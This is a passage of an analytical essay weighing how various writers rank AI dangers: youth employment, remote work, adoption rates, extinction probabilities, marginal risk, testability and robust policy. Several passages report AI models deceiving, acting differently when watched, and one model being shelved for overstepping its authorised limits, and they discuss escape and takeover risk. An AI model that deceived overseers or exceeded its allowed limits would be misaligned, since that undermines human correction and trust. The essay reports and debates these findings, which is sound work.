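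In their model, job losses depend heavily on how quickly AI makes businesses more efficient. If the improvement comes all at once, the hours that employers pay for immediately fall by 4.6%. If it is spread over seven years, they fall by only about 0.25% and recover after about seven years. In a country with 160 million workers, the sudden change would eliminate the equivalent of 7 million jobs, compared with 400,000 for the gradual one.

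The result comes only from a model, and both authors list a private company, micro1, as an affiliation. But it is a problem for Andreessen, who wants to drive AI into the economy as fast as possible. He argues that new jobs will appear but doesn't address how long people must wait for them, and in this model, following his advice would make the wait much more painful.

### Young workers and remote work

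AI has not caused mass unemployment so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. Total employment at the firms in these records grew by about 6% from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026. Even in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI, it grew by about 4%.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. This left employment in the exposed occupations about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Older workers show no comparable gap. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright rather than as a helper.

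Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all this. When they compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs falls from 18 percentage points to 9. The gap is also larger in their sample than in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 13 points in their payroll records but only 2 points in a large Census survey, too small to distinguish from zero.

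Remote work is a rival explanation for the fall in the share of new hires who are junior. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They argue that managers find it harder to supervise and train beginners who work from home, so they prefer experienced hires. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home, which makes the two causes hard to separate. When each is analysed alone, a rise of two standard deviations in exposure to it predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share. When Lambert and Schindler include both, the effect of remote work remains and most of the effect of AI disappears.

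The timing of the decline in junior hiring gives them some support. Harvard economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that it began about six months before ChatGPT appeared. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI* (2026) describes a study by Joshua Mask, who found that new workers in occupations suited to remote work earn less than others, but found no consistent harm from exposure to AI.

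Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that accounting for remote work only narrows their gap from 18 points to 15. They also find slower growth for exposed young workers in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they applied a method close to Lambert and Schindler's to their own records, AI was still associated with a fall in junior hiring, so the disagreement probably comes from the data. They accept that exposed jobs were already declining relative to others before ChatGPT, but say this only reversed a pandemic boom. By late 2022 these jobs were roughly back at their earlier position, and then they kept falling.

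The continued fall is the best reason to think AI is partly responsible. Remote work spread mainly in 2020 and 2021, but the gap for young workers was still widening in 2026. However, employers may have taken years to adjust to remote work. Lambert and Schindler, whose data end in 2025, say they haven't ruled out strong effects from AI. The two causes may also have worked together. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, Deming suggests that remote work split junior jobs into routine, machine-readable tasks, which would have been easier to hand to AI.

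Figures for recent graduates do little to show which explanation is right. In the second quarter of 2026, 5.6% of recent American graduates were unemployed and 42% were underemployed, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York data in *The Capability Transfer* (2026). However, the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* shows that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. Something broader than AI has probably made it harder for young people to find work.

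Whatever leads firms to stop hiring beginners, the harm could outlast the first few years. People become experienced accountants and programmers by doing junior jobs, so these firms may later find too few experts to supervise their AI. The shortage would be a particular problem if, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, supervision becomes a large part of human work.

### How fast firms are adopting AI

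Data on AI use can partly test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will take decades to transform the economy. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but mostly so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

Firms were also slow to start using AI. According to Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment*, only 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau in September 2023 that they used it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite later studies that found close to half of American workers use AI, though surveys of workers and surveys of firms aren't directly comparable.

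That is quick compared with factory electrification. It may also be quicker than the spread of personal computers, which only 20% of American adults had adopted three years after the first mass-market model, though Narayanan and Kapoor note that a computer cost far more than a chatbot. A worker also counts as a user whether she has rebuilt her whole job around AI or drafts one email a week with it, so these figures don't refute the prediction of slow change. A better test would be how many working hours involve AI and whether firms have reorganised to take advantage of it.

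The employment data bear on the same prediction. If AI caused most of the gap for young workers, it substantially affected one group within four years, sooner than Narayanan and Kapoor's account would suggest, though they did warn of this kind of harm. If remote work caused most of the gap, AI is spreading as slowly as they expected, but there is less evidence so far that it is damaging work as they fear.

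## How the order of dangers is justified

Ranking dangers requires a standard for comparing them, which data alone can't supply. Better data might show whether AI or remote work has kept young people out of first jobs, but not how much those jobs matter compared with a 1% chance of extinction. These writers use several standards, which can rank the same danger first or last, and they seldom say which one they have in mind. Some ask how likely a danger is, or how much of it AI adds. Others ask whether anyone can test the claim, or which policies would still make sense if it were false.

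### One per cent of everyone

Belrose and Pope justify their order by probability. In their joint essay, as Byrnes quotes it, they call a 1% risk of extinction from AI "a tail risk worth considering" but deny that it is the world's dominant risk. Belrose later said that the figure leaves out misuse. A 1% probability is easily low enough to support their denial if "dominant" means "most likely to happen", but most people who compare dangers also care how many people would die.

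An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 1% chance that misaligned AI kills all 8 billion people, and a 20% chance that someone uses AI to cause a disaster that kills 10 million. Multiplying each chance by the number of deaths gives the expected deaths:

Misalignment: 0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million

Misuse: 0.20 × 10 million = 2 million

The misuse disaster is twenty times as likely, but the misalignment disaster has forty times as many expected deaths. For the expected deaths to be equal, a misuse disaster with a 20% chance would have to kill 400 million people, roughly five times as many as died in the Second World War, or the chance of the misalignment disaster would have to fall to one in 4,000. A low probability alone therefore isn't enough to rank misalignment second, and counting future generations would widen the gap.

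The optimists could still rank misuse first by the same standard if they rejected the example's limit of 10 million deaths from misuse. If there were also a 1% chance that a terrorist's engineered plague killed everyone, misuse would account for 82 million expected deaths and rank first. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply that criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor's view, also takes this danger seriously and calls biosecurity the most concrete catastrophic risk. But an optimist who ranks misuse first on these grounds has to argue for a probability like that 1%.

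Belrose appealed to history to judge a related danger, that one reckless or malicious actor causes a disaster with AI. She thought the odds were far below 50%, while her critic thought they were about even. The critic replied that counting past extinctions is meaningless, since nobody would be here to count them if one had happened. Belrose disagreed and called this kind of reasoning from history fairly normal. She has a point, because a disaster that killed a third of humanity would have left plenty of people to record it, and such disasters have been rare.

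However, "far below 50%" could mean 20% or 2%. In the example, those probabilities give 1.6 billion and 160 million expected deaths, both more than at 1%. Belrose's argument from history doesn't bring the probability down to 1%, so that figure has to rest mainly on her and Pope's technical reasons for expecting alignment to be easy.

The historical record also provides little evidence about machines that nobody has built. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, contrasts AI with terrorism, which has killed enough people for researchers to study the trend. AI has killed too few, and a trend based on today's systems would probably suggest a very low risk of extinction while providing almost no evidence about the systems people are worried about.

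### Whether anyone knows the number

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject Belrose and Pope's 1% as firmly as Greenblatt's 15%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they call estimates of extinction risk from AI "feelings dressed up as numbers", arguing that forecasters have only their personal judgement to rely on because neither past cases nor theory can establish how large that risk is.

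Their main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022. Over several months, AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting methods, debated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The experts' median estimate was 3%, though a quarter of them gave 12% or higher and a quarter gave 0.25% or lower. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Few changed their minds, although the organisers paid them to persuade others.

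These estimates cover extinction by AI in general, but they show how much the ranking depends on whose estimate one uses. Replacing the 1% in the example with the experts' 3% gives 240 million expected deaths, and using the superforecasters' 0.38% gives about 30 million. Both are far above the 2 million for misuse. A forecaster who put the chance at one in a million would get 8,000 expected deaths, and misuse would rank first.

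Nobody can tell from forecasters' track records which of them estimates very small risks more accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two people who know the true probability of every event they forecast. One reports it exactly, while the other never goes below 1% and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Under a common scoring rule, it would still take roughly a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure of detecting that the first forecaster is better.

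Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting its dangers. The same scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns a zero chance to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to aim high. They acknowledge in a footnote that forecasters might err in the other direction too, but they set this aside because they think people who want governments to restrict freedom should have to justify their numbers. That is a reasonable rule about who has to make the case, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

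Their complaint about weak evidence has some independent support. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers for the assumptions behind existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little to back them up.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if billions of lives are at stake, even a 1% risk would call for drastic policies, and that governments would have to consider stopping AI development. This is why they think it so important that nobody has good grounds for the 1% estimate. Their reasoning is also a problem for Belrose and Pope, who offer the same number as a reason for calm. Belrose would reply that stopping AI has its own risks, including the lasting tyranny she fears a global pause could bring.

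One reader of the essay asked whether the uncertainty also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim. If nobody can estimate the risk, how can they be confident that restricting AI is "likely to increase x-risk"? They could answer that they rely on a causal argument rather than a number, namely that restrictions leave society dependent on a few models and companies. But people who fear misalignment have causal arguments too, and without probabilities, both sides need some other way to decide whose argument should count for more.

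### An asteroid and a war

Narayanan and Kapoor instead look at the kind of uncertainty. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay compares an asteroid with a nuclear war. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was already on course either to hit or to miss, so the 2% reflected only what the astronomers didn't know, and further measurements settled the question. If an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, more measurement is unlikely to settle whether one will happen, because so much depends on events and decisions that haven't happened yet.

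They call a risk speculative if it may be zero and research could determine whether it is. They put catastrophic misalignment in this category because it requires several assumptions about how AI systems work and how people use them, and the danger doesn't exist if any of the necessary assumptions is false.

This distinction gives no reason to count only dangers that we know to be real. Doing so would exclude the 80 million expected deaths from misalignment and restore the optimists' order, with misuse first. But someone who is 90% sure that catastrophic misalignment is impossible, and who thinks the risk would be 10% if it were possible, still faces a 1% risk overall. Astronomers kept measuring YR4's path while it was uncertain, which took little effort, and they had seven years to act on bad news.

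The AI Futures Project makes two objections. The first is that the distinction is incoherent. Someone who could see the future would also put the risk of nuclear war at 0% or 100%, and an ordinary forecaster's estimate could change greatly with knowledge of a fact that already exists, such as whether Xi Jinping plans to invade Taiwan soon. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates of the chance of nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold in their estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The AI Futures Project accepts that AI is harder to forecast, but considers the difference one of degree.

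Narayanan and Kapoor have a good reply to part of this. Forecasters disagree about how likely nuclear war is, but nobody thinks the risk is zero, because the weapons exist and the United States has used them. Nobody has similarly shown that an AI takeover is possible. The distinction therefore seems coherent, if blurry, but it doesn't measure how much a danger matters.

The second objection is that setting speculative risks aside leads to disaster. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" looked at how fast it was spreading and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" thought very bad outcomes were rare and distrusted the mathematics, even if they couldn't say what was wrong with it. The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor reason like the base-raters. It says they treat great uncertainty about a danger as a reason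 to act as if they were certain of safety.

COVID-19 is an easy example to choose in hindsight. The AI Futures Project also mentions the scare over Halley's Comet in 1910, which proved unfounded. The growthers had case counts that doubled every few days, and no one has a count like that for AI takeovers. The comparison is a good argument against waiting for certainty before acting, but a weaker one for expensive restrictions.

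It may also be unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor. The AI Futures Project admits that the two men don't explicitly tell governments to neglect speculative risks. They recommend that governments treat gathering evidence as a major goal in its own right, by funding research and better monitoring how people use AI and how it fails. The asteroid example would suggest the same approach. But astronomers could watch YR4 from a safe distance, whereas the question about AI might not be settled until the catastrophe happens.

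### The same doubts about other dangers

If speculative risks deserve less weight, so do several of the dangers these writers put first. Narayanan and Kapoor rank the loss of social trust above catastrophic dangers. But the AI Futures Project points out that nobody knows whether AI will damage trust or improve it, and that no precise model exists for this either.

These writers could reply that many systemic harms have already happened. Governments use facial recognition to find protesters, and the Industrial Revolution made many workers' lives worse. These precedents show that the risks of surveillance and inequality aren't zero. The case for harm to social trust is weaker, since AI could either strengthen or erode it.

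Pope's fear is harder to defend in this way. Tyrannies are common in history, but the permanent one he fears would be new. It depends on whether obedient AI can replace the soldiers and officials whose disobedience has helped bring down earlier dictators. That may be impossible, and research could help us find out, so lasting tyranny is a speculative risk by Narayanan and Kapoor's definition. Belrose's estimate of a 30% to 40% chance of tyranny under a successful global pause has no better basis than the extinction estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise, because no government has ever enforced such a pause.

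China already sells surveillance equipment abroad, so part of the danger of Chinese dominance is not speculative. But Andreessen's ranking depends on AI giving China decisive power over the West, and nobody knows whether AI can do that for any country. He can't consistently dismiss one danger because it rests on unproven assumptions about advanced AI and then rank first a danger that rests on different unproven assumptions.

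None of this shows that tyranny or Chinese dominance is unlikely. A writer can rely on judgement to rank them first, as long as people who fear misalignment can rely on theirs.

### What AI adds

Marginal risk is the harm AI adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. If a terrorist can find instructions in a library, for example, banning an open model that repeats them will prevent very little. Narayanan and Kapoor worked with a large group of colleagues to develop a framework for assessing marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They note that policymakers and advisory bodies have found the idea useful for comparing open-weight models with proprietary ones.

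This is a sensible way to decide what to restrict, but it doesn't help the optimists justify ranking misuse above misalignment. Suppose the disaster in the invented example had a 15% chance of happening even if nobody had AI. AI then adds only 5 percentage points, or 500,000 expected deaths. Misaligned AI can't kill anyone unless somebody builds it, so AI adds all 80 million deaths expected from misalignment. Expected deaths from misalignment are then 160 times those from misuse, up from 40 times.

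Inequality and authoritarian government are also older than AI, so they rank lower by this standard too. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that people suffer from the whole of a danger, not just the part AI adds. That is a good reason to spend money on preventing pandemics or protecting newspapers, but it doesn't make those problems the main danger of AI.

### What would prove it wrong

In his a16z essay, Andreessen calls the fear of extinction unscientific. He asks "What is the testable hypothesis?" and how anyone would know that AI was entering a danger zone. He says that people who fear extinction mostly answer that he can't prove it won't happen.

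These are good questions, and "you can't prove it won't" is a poor answer because it would justify fear of almost anything. But even if a claim is hard to test as a whole, parts of it may be easy to test. Researchers can check whether AI systems ignore limits when doing so helps them finish a task, whether they behave differently when there are signs that someone is watching, and whether more capable systems do these things more or less often. Some results are already available. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have shown some degree of deception, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

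Andreessen could fairly say that a model overstepping in a test is very different from a model destroying a civilisation. Test results can make the fear of that destruction more or less reasonable, but only a catastrophe could confirm it.

His own views are no easier to test. He says AI can't have goals because it isn't alive, and it is hard to imagine an experiment that would change his mind, since he could describe any behaviour as the output of a program. He also gives no date or measurement that would show whether China was about to win "global AI dominance". If a danger must be testable to be taken seriously, the danger he ranks first fails that requirement, as does the one he ridicules.

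Narayanan and Kapoor do better, because they say they have tried to make predictions that would show whether AI is behaving like normal technology. They suggest watching how quickly people adopt new AI applications. They also say that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI came to improve itself without human help.

### Policies that survive a wrong guess

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust probabilities and expect experts to keep disagreeing, so they want governments to choose robust policies, which remain useful, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions turn out to be false. Many of the measures they put under resilience meet this standard. For example, a hospital that repairs its software is safer from both criminals and rogue AI.

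Favouring robust policies, those that help in every case, could restore something close to the optimists' order. A government could put defences against misuse first for that reason, without deciding that misalignment is a smaller danger. However, this order ranks policies rather than dangers, since an enormous danger can still have no robust remedy.

A second invented example shows what the standard leaves out. Suppose a government can either pay for software repairs or require a licence to build powerful AI. If AI is normal technology, the repairs are worth 5 points and the licences do 10 points of harm by protecting large companies from competition. If AI could escape control, the repairs are worth 2 points and the licences 5,000, because they might prevent a catastrophe. The robust choice is the repairs, which help either way. But if p is the chance that AI could escape control, the licences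 are worth more on average when

−10(1 − p) + 5,000p > 5(1 − p) + 2p

which is true whenever p is above about 0.3%. A government that refuses to estimate p and chooses only the repairs is acting much as it would if it had estimated p and found it tiny.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object that the 5,000 is as much a guess as any probability. They think restrictions might make a catastrophe more likely, in which case the licences would do harm in both situations. They also make the moral argument that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Unlike a grant for software repairs, a licence limits freedom in this way, so it needs a stronger justification even if both would save the same number of lives.

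The AI Futures Project asks whether laws against bias in AI would meet that standard, since people disagree about bias too. Narayanan and Kapoor could distinguish between laws that respond to discrimination that has already happened and laws based on a forecast. The distinction seems fair, but it makes the order of dangers depend on how much evidence there is, and a fast-growing danger may do great harm before there is much evidence of it.

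These writers' own programme is not always robust either, since their cautious support for open models could do serious harm if they are wrong about superintelligence. This suggests that they are judging which mistake is more likely, much as a forecaster would.

### What both sides accept

Some policies don't require anyone to settle the ranking of dangers. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon transforms the world. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), lists eleven points of agreement. It grew out of a July 2025 workshop where some of the group had tried and failed to find strong disagreements about the near future.

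They agree that alignment is unsolved, and that on the current path AI systems will remain misaligned in ways that tests often miss. They therefore think people should treat every system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. They would not let today's AI run nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions on its own. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's low ranking of misalignment, because Narayanan and Kapoor never relied on alignment to keep people safe. It is harder to reconcile with Belrose and Pope's confidence in training.

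Both sides also want the law to make leading developers disclose their safety measures. They want independent auditors to examine models during and after training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and governments with enough expertise to follow what the companies are doing. They think it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, but not by "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible". They agree that a rapid improvement in AI's capabilities would be dangerous, and potentially catastrophic, if it happened in secret.

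They differ about what comes later. The statement uses "strong AGI" for AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. Both sides think AI will be a normal technology until then, but would stop being one if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for the arrival of strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They say that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed, which is the sort of test Andreessen asks for.

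A shorter test would be more useful, but the obvious candidates don't distinguish between the two sides. All the signatories thought AI might match or beat the best humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, even on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle-like environments, so even a perfect score would do little to show which side is right. None of them would be very surprised, either, if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They said they were working on measurements that would show earlier which future to expect.

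They also still disagree about how much alignment matters. Narayanan and Kapoor think that it helps but that other controls can manage the effects of AI. *AI 2027* agrees about weaker systems but expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so it considers solving alignment extremely important. The statement takes no position on open-weight models or chip exports, where a policy that reduces one danger may increase another. A government deciding on these issues still needs to know which danger it fears more.
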